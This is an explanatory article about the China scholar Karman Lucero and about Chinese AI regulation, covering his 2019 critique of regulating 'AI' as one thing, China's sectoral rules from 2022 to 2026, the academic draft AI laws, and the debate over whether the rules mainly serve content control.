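# Karman Lucero on Chinese AI law and US–China AI governance

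## Karman Lucero's career and the Chinese rules he studies

Karman Lucero is a lawyer and a Senior Fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. He studies how China governs new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), and organises unofficial meetings where Chinese and American experts discuss how to govern it. China's first binding rules specific to AI took effect in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, counted China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) among the first binding national AI regulations anywhere. China's legislature has not passed a law on AI as a whole, so what foreigners call "China's AI law" is a set of narrower rules from several bodies.

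### Career

Before law school, Lucero taught in Manghuai, a rural township in Yunnan, southwest China, as a fellow of the education non-profit Teach for China. He speaks and reads Mandarin. He has a BA in history and a JD from Columbia University. As a law student there, he was editor-in-chief of the *Columbia Journal of Asian Law*, which later published his longest work on Chinese AI policy. The fullest account of his early career is his biography at DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

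Two of Lucero's jobs before Yale dealt with AI. At Microsoft's US Government Affairs Office, he worked on AI and telecommunications law and policy, and on criminal justice reform. At the Data & Society Research Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, he joined the Intelligence and Autonomy project and researched the impact of AI on law and society. Data & Society, which lists him among its alumni, says he also worked at the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers economic sanctions, and with the United Nations Assistance to the Khmer Rouge Trials, the UN's part in the Cambodian tribunal. His contributor page at Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, closely matches the DigiChina account. None of these biographies gives dates for the early jobs.

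Paul Gewirtz, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, founded the Paul Tsai China Center in 1999 as the China Law Center. It researches and teaches legal development in China and US–China relations, according to *Professor Paul Gewirtz*, a profile by Sunnylands, a Californian foundation that hosts diplomatic meetings. The Center also runs legal reform projects with government and academic institutions in China. Gewirtz leads a dialogue between former senior officials of the two countries, according to ChinaFile's *Paul Gewirtz*. So Lucero's mix of scholarship and bringing people together for discussion is typical of the Center's work.

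In August 2024 his title there was associate research scholar and fellow. By October 2025 he was a senior fellow, and he still had that title in May 2026, when Yale Center Beijing announced a talk by him. According to the announcement, he has organised "multiple ongoing track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues" on domestic and transnational AI governance, and has been a visiting scholar at Peking University and Renmin University of China.

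### Track one, track 1.5 and track two

Diplomats use track numbers as shorthand for who takes part in talks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, defines track one as official diplomacy, in which governments deal with each other directly through diplomats, heads of state and other officials. A summit between the American and Chinese presidents is track one, as are most negotiations at the United Nations.

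In track 1.5 talks, government representatives meet non-governmental experts in a less formal setting. NTI gives the example of the China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which ran between 2004 and 2019, first under a think tank called the Center for Strategic and International Studies and later under the Pacific Forum.

Track two talks include no serving officials. Participants usually know their governments' views but need not defend them, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). That can make the discussion more open, and a group that keeps meeting over several years can build some trust. USIP adds that both track 1.5 and track two talks work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process.

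Journalists often use the terms more loosely. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) used "Track Two" for the whole network of private meetings that think tanks and universities run between American and Chinese experts. Lucero's dialogues include academics, people from companies and policy makers, and span both Track 1.5 and Track Two.

### Writing and interviews on AI

Lucero's public record on AI is a short list, and more than half of it is speech.

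Lucero's longest piece by a wide margin is the 78-page article *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future*, published in autumn 2019 in the *Columbia Journal of Asian Law* (volume 33, issue 1). Lucero (2019) argued that China's declarations about AI had so far served rhetorical and political ends more than substantive ones, and that this was harming the country's legal institutions. The article came out more than two years before the first of China's binding AI rules took effect, so it could not assess them.

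Five years later, Lucero published his one essay for a general readership, *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*. He argued that unofficial channels could achieve much more than the constrained official dialogue between the US and Chinese governments. Project Syndicate distributes opinion columns to newspapers around the world, and its *Karman Lucero* page dates the essay to 9 August 2024 and lists no other piece by him.

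On 24 September 2024, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing released a podcast with Lucero, *AI and China-U.S.: A Bridge or Barrier?* It covered AI's effect on economic ties, security and technological collaboration between the two countries, and the obstacles to cooperation.

Lucero gives a longer statement of his views in *Interview with Karman Lucero* (Xiao, 2025), which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai dated 22 October 2025. The interview probably took place some months earlier, since Lucero spoke of a Trump administration policy on AI governance that he expected in July. He divided AI governance into two questions: who has the chips, computing power, talent and data to develop AI, and how to govern what companies, countries and private actors then do with it.

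Lucero called capacity building "arguably the most critical challenge" for nearly every country other than the United States and China, and said private companies seeking new markets were doing more of it than governments. He had some sympathy for governments that want AI under their own control, because a foreign supplier might switch a system off and models pick up cultural and political assumptions from their training data. But he expected such demands to fragment the world further and weaken international institutions. He also advised countries against a one-size-fits-all approach, because binding law gives investors clarity in some fields while flexible standards better suit experimental ones.

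On 18 May 2026, Lucero and Han Wu, a partner at the Chinese law firm King & Wood, gave the talk that Yale Center Beijing had announced. It was the first in a series comparing American and Chinese legal approaches to AI. The two lawyers were to discuss how real disputes over what goes into AI systems (copyrighted works, personal data) and what comes out of them (deepfakes, misinformation) might have ended under the other country's law.

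In *Karman Lucero*, an undated transcript on archive.tw, Lucero introduced himself at a meeting with students. He said that besides technology governance, he studies "how China engages in information control within its borders", and that he wanted to hear how Taiwan keeps its society open.

### Statutes, plans and ministry rules

The force of a Chinese legal instrument depends on who issued it. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee passes statutes, which rank highest after the constitution. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law are statutes that strongly affect AI, though they are not about it. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a survey for practising lawyers, notes a partial exception. In 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an Article 20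 on AI, which requires the state to support innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below the legislature. It can issue administrative regulations, which are binding law, but its best-known document on AI is a plan, which sets goals and assigns tasks to ministries and local governments. Officials take the plan seriously and it tends to attract funding, but a company cannot be fined for breaching it.

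Most of what outsiders call Chinese AI regulation is one rank lower still, in rules that ministries and agencies of similar standing issue within their own fields. Their titles usually contain "provisions" or "measures", often preceded by "interim", "provisional" or "trial". The rules bind companies, but they must be based on higher law, which prevails where the two conflict. Their advantage is speed, because an agency can write a rule for one technology while the legislature is still considering whether to pass a statute. Legal 500 describes the result as a "small-incision" approach of issuing one targeted rule after another.

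Technical standards add detail to the rules. Mandatory national standards, prefixed GB, are legally binding in the areas they cover. Recommended standards, prefixed GB/T, are not binding, but regulators and companies refer to them when judging compliance. China's standards agency issued 27 national standards on AI in 2025.

Chinese courts decide AI disputes under general law. The Beijing Internet Court has recognised copyright in an AI-generated image because the user made enough creative choices, while courts in Suzhou and Shanghai have refused it in other cases where they found too little human contribution.

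China has no comprehensive AI law, which would rank above the ministry rules. The State Council proposed drafting one in June 2023, and two groups of academics then published competing drafts (McLellan, Leung and Qu 2024, *Regulating AI in China*). The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft.

### The Cyberspace Administration of China

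The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and leads the drafting of most of its AI rules. It is as much a Communist Party body as a state one, because it also serves, under a second name, as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

The CAC writes rules, runs the filing system in which companies register their algorithms, carries out security assessments and coordinates enforcement against online services. A firm must register before it can offer generative AI to the Chinese public, and by the end of 2025 the CAC had registered 748 such services, according to Lawfare. Another 435 applications or features, which run on already registered models, had completed a separate, lesser filing. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those with missing registrations, and in June it opened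 a platform where the public can report violations.

China has no dedicated AI regulator, and several agencies share responsibility for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and helps write technical standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection, and the Ministry of Public Security pursues fraud and other crimes that involve AI.

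### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 rules

- July 2017: the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030.
- March 2022: the Algorithm provisions, on recommendation algorithms in online services, took effect. The CAC had published them that January, as ISD's *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally* records.
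- January 2023: enforcement began of the Deep synthesis provisions, on AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video. "Deep synthesis" was an earlier Chinese term for generative AI, according to The Diplomat's *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (2023).
- August 2023: the Interim Measures, on generative AI services for the public in China, took effect on the 15th, a date that *A Red Flag*, a note from Harvard's Journal of Law and Technology, confirms. A draft had come out in April and the final text in July.
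- September 2025: the labelling measures, on marking AI-generated content as such, took effect on the 1st together with a mandatory national standard. In the same month the national committee for cybersecurity standards updated its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from 2024.
- March 2026: trial measures on ethics review for AI research and products took effect.
- July 2026: measures on human-like AI services, meaning companion chatbots and others that offer sustained emotional interaction, took effect. The CAC and four other agencies had issued them on 10 April, and the University of Cologne's law blog calls them the first national regulation anywhere devoted to such services. Separate measures on "digital virtual humans" are still in draft.

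## The argument against regulating AI as one thing, and China's draft AI laws

In his 2019 article, Lucero argued that "AI" is too broad a term to write a law around, a legal argument that would apply in any country. He also made a political argument about China, that claiming authority over so vague a subject would strengthen the central government at first but later damage the agencies and courts it governs through. Much of the article is prediction because it predates China's binding AI rules.

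### The missing definition

Engineers have mostly managed without a definition of AI. Lucero points out that Alan Turing's test avoids the question of what intelligence is by checking only whether an observer can tell a machine's behaviour from a person's. In the definitions Lucero collected, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called AI a "salad bowl" of disciplines, and the consultancy Eurasia Group used it as a blanket term for techniques that make existing processes smarter. Researchers can work with such loose definitions, but a regulator has to specify who must do what.

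Lucero doubted that a law ordering AI to be "ethical" would mean any more than one ordering people to be good. Laws usually forbid particular acts instead, such as murder.

Lucero's example is a self-driving car that causes a crash. The law holds people liable, not machines, so a court must first decide how to classify the car's AI. The manufacturer is liable if the court treats the AI as the manufacturer's property or agent, and the owner is liable if the court treats it as the owner's tool. The software is the same in both cases, and calling it "AI" does not help the court choose.

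Lucero concluded that laws on AI could come to regulate "everything and nothing at all". Almost any software might fall under them, yet they could achieve nothing because officials and judges would disagree about what they required and apply them inconsistently. He conceded that even the law of murder needs interpretation, so his claim is one of degree. One possible reply is that a legislature can narrow a broad term with lists and thresholds, as was later attempted in one Chinese proposal.

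### The 2017 plan

The State Council's 2017 plan set monetary targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 for China's "core" AI industry and for "related" industries, without making clear how the two differ. It also included a timetable for a first set of AI laws, regulations and norms by 2025 and a more comprehensive set by 2030, with little detail on what those laws would contain.

Lucero read the plan as a message to two audiences. The message to foreigners was that China would lead the world in both building and governing AI. The message to Chinese citizens, companies and officials was that AI would drive growth and help the government predict threats, and that the central government would stay in charge of whatever AI changed.

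Vagueness helped with both audiences, because who is ahead in AI depends on what one counts. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, divided AI into four waves of applications and put China in the lead, or close to it, in three. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, scored countries on hardware, research, data and commercial activity, and gave China 17 points to America's 33. A government that controls the definition can therefore declare itself the winner. Lucero thought the contest was more about this than about the technology itself.

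Local governments copied the plan, often word for word. A Tsinghua University report he cites counted at least 845 provincial-level policy documents on AI. Fujian promised more than 50 nationally influential AI businesses, Sichuan promised 30, and Tianjin promised breakthroughs in 100 "key general technologies". Ding remarked that hitting such a target might earn someone a promotion, and that missing it probably had no political consequences.

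### Strategic ambiguity and institutional decay

Lucero uses the term "strategic ambiguity" to describe what the central government gains from vague law. The government can decide afterwards what the law required, and companies and junior officials who are unsure tend to do more than the text demands.

His main example is a 2018 national standard on personal information. The text calls for explicit consent before a company collects sensitive data, but one of its chief drafters, Hong Yanqing, said that implied consent was enough. The Cybersecurity Law, which gives the standard its legal backing, does not define consent. So a company cannot be sure whether it complies until an official tells it, and different agencies may disagree. The central government can then correct any of them.

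Ambiguity becomes a problem when officials cannot tell what their own government wants. Lucero called this "chaotic ambiguity" and expected it to cause institutional decay, in which agencies get worse at gathering and sharing information and at dividing up tasks.

Officials who have promised success will report it, which makes the government's information less reliable. "Developing AI" has no end point, so success is easier to exaggerate than with a high-speed railway, which is either running or not. Lucero cited the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to overtake other countries' farm and industrial output, as an extreme precedent. Officials recorded a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tons, which economists later put at about 215 million. Lucero seriously doubted that AI policy would lead to famine, but he thought similar political pressure could hide problems from the government.

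Officials' fear of punishment makes this worse. The Party's anti-corruption campaign had investigated 2.7 million officials and punished more than 1.5 million, and the Party had begun to treat inaction as a form of corruption too. Officials may seem to be obstructing a national goal if they regulate AI strictly, and may have to answer for an accident if they are lenient.

Responsibilities also overlap. In November 2017 the science ministry set up an office of 15 bodies to carry out the plan, including the ministries of transport, education and finance, and three military organisations. Lucero found no clear division of responsibility among them. If a hacker crashes a self-driving car, for example, the case involves transport, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

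Courts could resolve some of these problems, but Lucero did not expect Chinese courts to do so, because their judges answer to the Party and face the same political risks as other officials. He cited Benjamin Liebman, a scholar of Chinese law, who found that Chinese courts often innovate, but mostly in ways that shield judges from criticism without adding to their authority. Lucero knew of no one in China who had brought a civil suit over the unfair use of an algorithm. The Supreme People's Court was considering software that would compare judges' decisions with similar cases and warn of "abnormal judgments". Lucero worried that judges would learn to match the software's output instead of applying the law to the case in front of them.

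Most of this evidence is about Chinese government in general. The protest figures Lucero cites as a sign of decay, for instance, run from 1994 to 2008, ending nine years before the AI plan. The article gives good reasons to think that AI policy could make an anxious bureaucracy worse, but its abstract treats the damage as already under way, which the evidence does not establish.

### Regulating uses instead

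Lucero proposes that governments start from how AI is used. They should ask what changes when an industry adopts a technology and whether existing law can deal with those changes, then equip the responsible institution to respond. The transport ministry might write safety and liability rules for self-driving cars, and the education ministry privacy rules for automated tutors.

The rules Lucero cites can all work without the word "AI". His American examples include an Indiana statute whose definition of an insurance score covers algorithms, a Maine law that requires disclosure of any algorithm used in auditing human-services fraud, and a California bill that responded to algorithm-driven gig work by making many gig workers employees.

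Besides narrow drafting, Lucero wanted companies and civil society groups in China to feel safe discussing the harm AI does. He argued that independent courts and civil liberties groups express liberal values but are also practical, because they respond to problems that no central planner foresaw. China could adopt his drafting advice and ignore the rest. In the 2025 Fudan interview, he warned against one-size-fits-all regulation, which suggests that he still holds the same general view.

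### What China did next

Starting in 2021, China wrote rules for particular AI applications, from the Algorithm provisions to the Interim Measures. The best account of how it did so is *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) by Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan calls the rules "vertical" because each covers a group of related applications, whereas a "horizontal" law such as the European Union's AI Act tries to cover all applications. The Algorithm provisions do not contain the term "artificial intelligence".

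On paper, this is very close to what Lucero had recommended, but in practice the groups are large. The Algorithm provisions cover both social media feeds and the software that estimates food delivery times. The main author was also the CAC, whereas Lucero had imagined ministries updating the law in their own fields.

The history Sheehan traces does not look much like decay. The Algorithm provisions began with a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms chose what users saw. Journalists and academics then documented how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous working conditions, and the drafters added protections for workers. So information about harm reached regulators from outside government, though Lucero had feared that providing it would become too risky. Sheehan found the debate on AI rules unusually lively and open, perhaps because the subject was technical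 and new and ministries had few entrenched interests in it. He also saw no sign that President Xi was managing the details.

The regulators started with little technical knowledge and learned as they went. The Algorithm provisions created a registry in which companies file information on how they train and use their algorithms, and the CAC reused it in each later set of rules. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss the filings, the officials reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies resorted to metaphors to explain them. Sheehan considered such meetings awkward but probably necessary, since regulators learn from them what they do not know and whom they need to hire.

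The division of work also improved. The CAC wrote the drafts, often with experts from think tanks attached to other ministries, and then brought in other ministries to co-sign them. The CAC is not among the 15 bodies on Lucero's list, so at least for online services, an agency outside the structure he examined handled the coordination he had found missing.

Some evidence supports him. Certain companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. The CAC finished the deep synthesis provisions five days before ChatGPT's release, and less than five months later it published a draft on generative AI that covered almost the same ground. That draft required training data to be true and accurate, which may be impossible for models trained on text from millions of websites. Sheehan acknowledged that this approach confuses companies, but said regulators accept the confusion because the technology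 changes so fast. After an active public debate, the final text was much less restrictive, which looks more like an institution correcting a mistake than one in decay.

Sheehan's study examines how national rules get written and does not test the courts or local government. Sheehan was also unsure whether the information in the registry would be useful. The study supports Lucero's point about strategic ambiguity, because synthetic content must "adhere to the correct political direction", which only the Party can define.

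### The 2023 model law

A comprehensive AI law would raise Lucero's definitional objection again. His article came out years before the academic drafts of such a law, and he was not among the specialists DigiChina invited to discuss the first draft. Applying his argument to the drafts therefore extends it, and he might not agree with the results.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, wrote the first draft, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft would apply to all development, provision and use of AI in China, and to activities abroad that affect Chinese interests. It would require AI work to be "people-centered" and to respect social ethics. This is close to an order to be good, which Lucero thought meaningless.

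The drafters narrowed this scope with a "negative list". Anyone developing or offering a product on the list would first need a permit, while products off the list would need only a filing. An applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and would need an emergency plan and specialists in safety and human supervision. The regulator would have 10 working days for a preliminary check and 45 days for a decision, with a possible extension of 10 more. A company would have to reapply if a new use or a new group of users changed the risk.

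With a list, a company could look up whether its product is covered instead of having to decide whether it counts as AI. This partly answers Lucero's objection, but the regulator would write and update the list itself, based on how much the AI matters to the economy and society and how much harm could follow if someone attacked or misused it. Most widely used systems could meet these criteria, and the central government could use their vagueness just as well as it could use a vague definition of AI.

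Several contributors to Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum of five specialists, had similar doubts. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the translation, thought the draft was unclear about how the regulator would compile the list. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology.

The duties on foundation models are harder to fit into Lucero's scheme. Foundation models are trained on large amounts of data, and other companies can adapt them to many uses. Jason Zhou noted that the draft does not define them, but it would require an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to report on them every year. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum, described their developers as gatekeepers and welcomed the draft's requirement that they help downstream companies explain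 and assess their products.

The case for such duties is that a fault in one foundation model can affect a tutoring app, a hospital and a car at once. If each ministry regulated only the uses in its own field, they might all demand that companies fix the same fault when those companies cannot fix it. This is probably the best reason to regulate some AI as AI, and it was much less visible in 2019.

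To divide authority among agencies, the model law would create a National AI Office responsible for both the development and the management of AI. The office would face the conflict that Lucero described between promoting AI and restraining it. Other departments would have to cooperate "based on their respective responsibilities", but this instruction would not limit their powers. Shi compared the existing overlap among regulators to a Chinese saying about nine dragons governing the water. She noted that several regulators still share responsibility for privacy, even though the Personal Information Protection Law gave the CAC a coordinating role. In her view, a new office would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and the law would have to limit the powers of existing agencies.

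Chen asked which AI harms existing law cannot address, essentially Lucero's question. Any new AI regulator would have to answer it before anyone could set the limits of its power.

The CASS-led group has continued to revise its text. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) kept the negative list and addressed open-source software, after Chen had criticised the first version for not treating it separately. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes a licensing system calibrated to risk.

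### The 2024 scholars' draft

In March 2024 a second group published a rival text. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the group, whose seven members came from six universities and a think tank under the industry ministry. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has almost the same scope as the CASS draft. It defines "general AI" as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" and multiple applications, so a court would still have to decide how broad those capabilities must be.

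It does better on liability, because it sets out situations in which a developer, provider or user is liable for the misuse of AI. In Lucero's self-driving car example, a court taking that approach would look at what each party did and could leave aside whether the AI is an agent or a tool.

Some of its other provisions are just as specific. Developers could train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use differed from the work's original purpose, did not unreasonably harm the owner, and conspicuously noted the source. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects could reject a decision made solely by AI and have it made again with human participation.

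These rules are clear because they are about copyright and automated decisions, and they could go into the existing laws on copyright and personal information, where Lucero would presumably have put them. A second statute might add to the confusion. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer in Webster and Zhou's forum, noted that the CASS draft already overlapped with data protection law, whose provisions on automated decisions had, to his knowledge, never been enforced. Repeating an unenforced right in a new law does not increase the capacity to enforce it, which was Lucero's main concern.

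Zhang and colleagues give several tasks to the "main oversight departments" for AI. Those at provincial level and above could appoint a new operator for a failing computing centre. The articles that assign these tasks do not specify which ministry they mean, so they do not resolve the overlap among the agencies.

### Where the legislation stands

In September 2018 the legislature put AI in the third category of its legislative plan, for subjects that need more research before anyone drafts a law. Lucero inferred in 2019 that no national AI law would appear for at least a couple of annual sessions, and seven years later there is still none. The academic drafts are weak evidence of what a national law would contain. A 2005 scholars' draft on personal information, described in Webster and Zhou's forum, stalled for years, and little of it appears in the law that took effect in 2021.

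The legislature has passed an article on AI as part of the amended Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee approved the amendment on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). The AI article uses the kind of general language that Lucero distrusted, but Legal 500 explains that later rules on AI can now cite a statute as their basis.

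Signals since then have been mixed. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reports that Zhao Leji, chair of the Standing Committee, said in March 2026 that the legislature would step up research on AI-related legislation. In the same speech he promised to formulate a financial law, which is a firmer commitment than research. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, says recent legislative work has turned away from a comprehensive, standalone statute.

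The State Council sounded more eager in May. Its agenda for the year included accelerating comprehensive AI legislation and, separately, improving the law on data, computing power, algorithms and major applications of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). "Comprehensive legislation" could mean a single AI law or a coordinated set of narrower ones, and only an official draft would show which.

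## Whether China's AI rules are mainly content control

In his August 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, Lucero wrote that the CAC had issued the only hard national rules on AI, and that these rules "focus primarily on content control rather than the management of specific, concrete risks". He was right that all three sets of rules then in force control content, but each also addresses some specific harm.

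### Lucero's account of the rules

Lucero reads the rules as requiring AI models to follow the Communist Party's narratives. The output of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) must conform to "socialist values" and to the Party's position on sensitive topics. He called the duties expansive but vague, and noted that they apply to technology companies, platforms, model developers and anyone else who offers AI to the public. The CAC had released its own chatbot, based on Xi Jinping Thought, the president's official doctrine.

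This claim covers only national rules written for AI. Lucero acknowledged in the same essay that China, like the United States, leaves much of AI regulation to the authorities in each sector, and that academics and companies advise on it.

Everyone involved must also respect the Party's "discourse power", its prerogative to lead any discussion of how to govern AI. Company heads have had little of this power since the government's crackdown on technology firms in 2021 and 2022. Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, cannot tour the world proposing ways to govern AI as Sam Altman of OpenAI can. Lucero says that developers, academics and regulators in China still argue constantly about the best approach, though not in public.

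Lucero credits the national regulators with cutting-edge expertise and the specialised internet courts with some of the best-trained jurists in the world. (Sheehan's account of CAC officials who struggled with companies' technical explanations is less flattering.) But these agencies and courts have limited authority, and the rules they apply are vague and shift with the political narrative. Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, describes the courts in much the same way in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She cites a saying among Chinese lawyers that law decides the small cases and politics the major ones.

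### The Algorithm provisions

The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina's English translation, 2022) contain plenty of content control. Article 6 requires recommendation services to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a stock phrase for upbeat material in line with official views. Article 11 lists where mainstream material must appear, including front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows. Services that carry news need a licence and may use only sources within a range set by the state. Any service with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning it could sway opinion or bring people together to act, must register its algorithm within 10 working days of launch and carry out a security assessment.

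The next chapter protects users from harms that have no obvious link to the Party. Users can refuse recommendations based on their personal characteristics, switch recommendations off, and delete the tags a service has attached to them. Platforms that assign work, such as food delivery apps, must protect workers' pay, rest and holidays. Sellers may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, explained in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that platforms charged returning customers and owners of expensive phones more because their data suggested they would pay it.

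The provisions address specific risks, but often as vaguely as they address politics. The article on workers sets no minimum pay or maximum hours, and the one on prices does not define "unreasonable". In the same forum, Helen Toner of Georgetown University doubted that the new user rights would change much. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, chooses videos largely based on what people watch and for how long, so deleting a few tags has little effect. She also found it hard to imagine many people turning off recommendations, since the recommendations are the reason to use the app.

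The rules do not set heavier penalties for breaching the political duties than for breaching the others. A company that denies users the opt-out risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000) if it refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious. The articles on mainstream values, workers and pricing carry no fine of their own, so officials have to punish breaches under other laws.

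Toner and Rogier Creemers, a lecturer at Leiden University, both commented on the August 2021 draft. Toner thought much of it was common sense and some of it was specific to China's controlled information environment, but she was most interested in the new measures for recommendation systems. Creemers called the draft the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to control which content people see first, beyond deleting some material and supplying other material. Besides political content, he saw concern for consumers and couriers, and a paternalism about the morality of online services that is largely absent in Europe and the United States.

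Creemers also pointed out that the draft did not aim to cover algorithms used by government bodies. He saw the same pattern in other recent Chinese laws, which gave people rights as consumers or employees but no strong, enforceable rights against the state. Someone could therefore object to a shopping app's algorithm but not to one used by the police. This fits Lucero's view that Chinese AI governance is about power, even where a rule has nothing to do with content.

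The CAC published the draft alone but issued the final text with the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. Graham Webster, who summarised the changes for DigiChina, thought a new ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct probably reflected the market regulator's role. The final text also required services to help protect older users from fraud, but it dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

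### The Deep synthesis provisions

The industry and public security ministries also signed the deep synthesis provisions, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022). These provisions impose stricter political duties. Under the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), companies must check users' real identities and review both what users enter and what the system produces. They must also keep a database for recognising illegal and "negative" content, and correct rumours that people spread with their tools. Nobody may use the technology to harm "the image of the nation".

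The main protection for individuals is consent. If a tool can edit faces or voices, its provider must prompt the user to notify the person being imitated and get that person's separate consent. This addresses a specific harm, but weakly, because the article does not require the provider to check that the person agreed.

The labelling rules are harder to classify. Providers must add a technical mark to everything their users generate or edit, and a conspicuous label to anything that might mislead the public, such as a cloned voice, a swapped face or text that imitates a person. Nobody may remove either. A label can warn the target of a phone scam, but the technical mark and the logs that providers must keep could also help the authorities trace a political satire to its maker. The text doesn't show whether preventing fraud or controlling content mattered more to its drafters.

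### The Interim Measures

Lucero's description best fits the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 begins with a duty to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", followed by a list of banned content, from subversion and separatism to obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Four more duties follow, on discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, other people's health and privacy, and the transparency and accuracy of the service.

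Article 7 requires developers to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information unless the law provides otherwise, and take effective measures to make the data more true, accurate, objective and diverse. Providers must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms only if the service could influence opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot's ability to give dangerous technical advice, for instance, does not trigger the assessment.

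Seven bodies issued the Interim Measures, including the state planning commission and the ministries of education and science, so it is a simplification to attribute them to the CAC. Angela Zhang regards the final text as a compromise after intense negotiation between the CAC and other authorities. She shows how much they softened the April 2023 draft:

- The draft held providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of what their models generated. The final text asks for effective measures to improve accuracy, so a company that has made a proper effort can comply even if its chatbot makes mistakes.
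- The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content. The final text has no deadline.
- The draft required providers to suspend or end service to users who broke the rules, including by breaching commercial or social ethics. The final text covers only illegal activity and also allows warnings or limits on some functions.
- The final text exempts research and in-house use that does not serve the public in China.
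- A ban on profiling users disappeared, which helped companies at the users' expense.

The duty to uphold socialist values survived and became the easiest to test. Singer and Sheehan (2026) note in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the Interim Measures gave companies no benchmark for such demands. Several months later TC260, the CAC's technical standards group, published detailed instructions for testing training data and model outputs for illegal content. This weakens Lucero's charge of vagueness but strengthens his point about priorities, since the authorities put their technical effort into content first.

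### Rules as a signal to industry

Angela Zhang explains the vague duties differently. She argues that most of the Interim Measures repeat existing law without settling anyone's rights. For example, developers must not infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but nothing explains what counts as infringement. In her view, the rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to investors, companies and junior officials that the leadership wants AI to grow.

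Zhang's argument depends on how Chinese officials work. Agencies and courts have wide discretion and look to the leadership for guidance on how to use it. A regulation that several ministries had to agree on is better evidence of what the leadership wants than a speech, and investors can learn as much from what the final text omits as from what it includes. In 2023 the government badly needed to reassure investors. Its crackdown had wiped more than US$1 trillion off the value of large technology companies, and youth unemployment had passed 20 percent. The Interim Measures promise "equal emphasis on development and security" and encourage shared computing power and public training data. Zhang concedes that the signal is weaker because the measures are only interim.

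Zhang and Lucero agree about content control. She names fear of losing control over public discourse as the major driver of China's early AI rules, and describes an approach that combines strict information control with leniency towards industry. They differ on the effect of vague rules. Lucero wrote in his 2019 article that strategic ambiguity made companies cautious, while Zhang thinks a gap in the rules can encourage companies if they have reason to expect mild enforcement. The same text can have both effects, because a company may feel safe about copyright and very unsafe about politics. Zhang's account better explains why the rules were softened in 2023, since Lucero does not consider in his essay why the CAC would give up powers it had just proposed for itself.

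### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 labelling measures regulate content, but not which opinions people may express. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator signed the measures, titled *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which build on the three earlier sets of rules. They are much less vague than those rules because an accompanying national standard sets out the technical details of the labels. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese policy experts celebrated the pairing of the measures with the standard as a "pioneering breakthrough".

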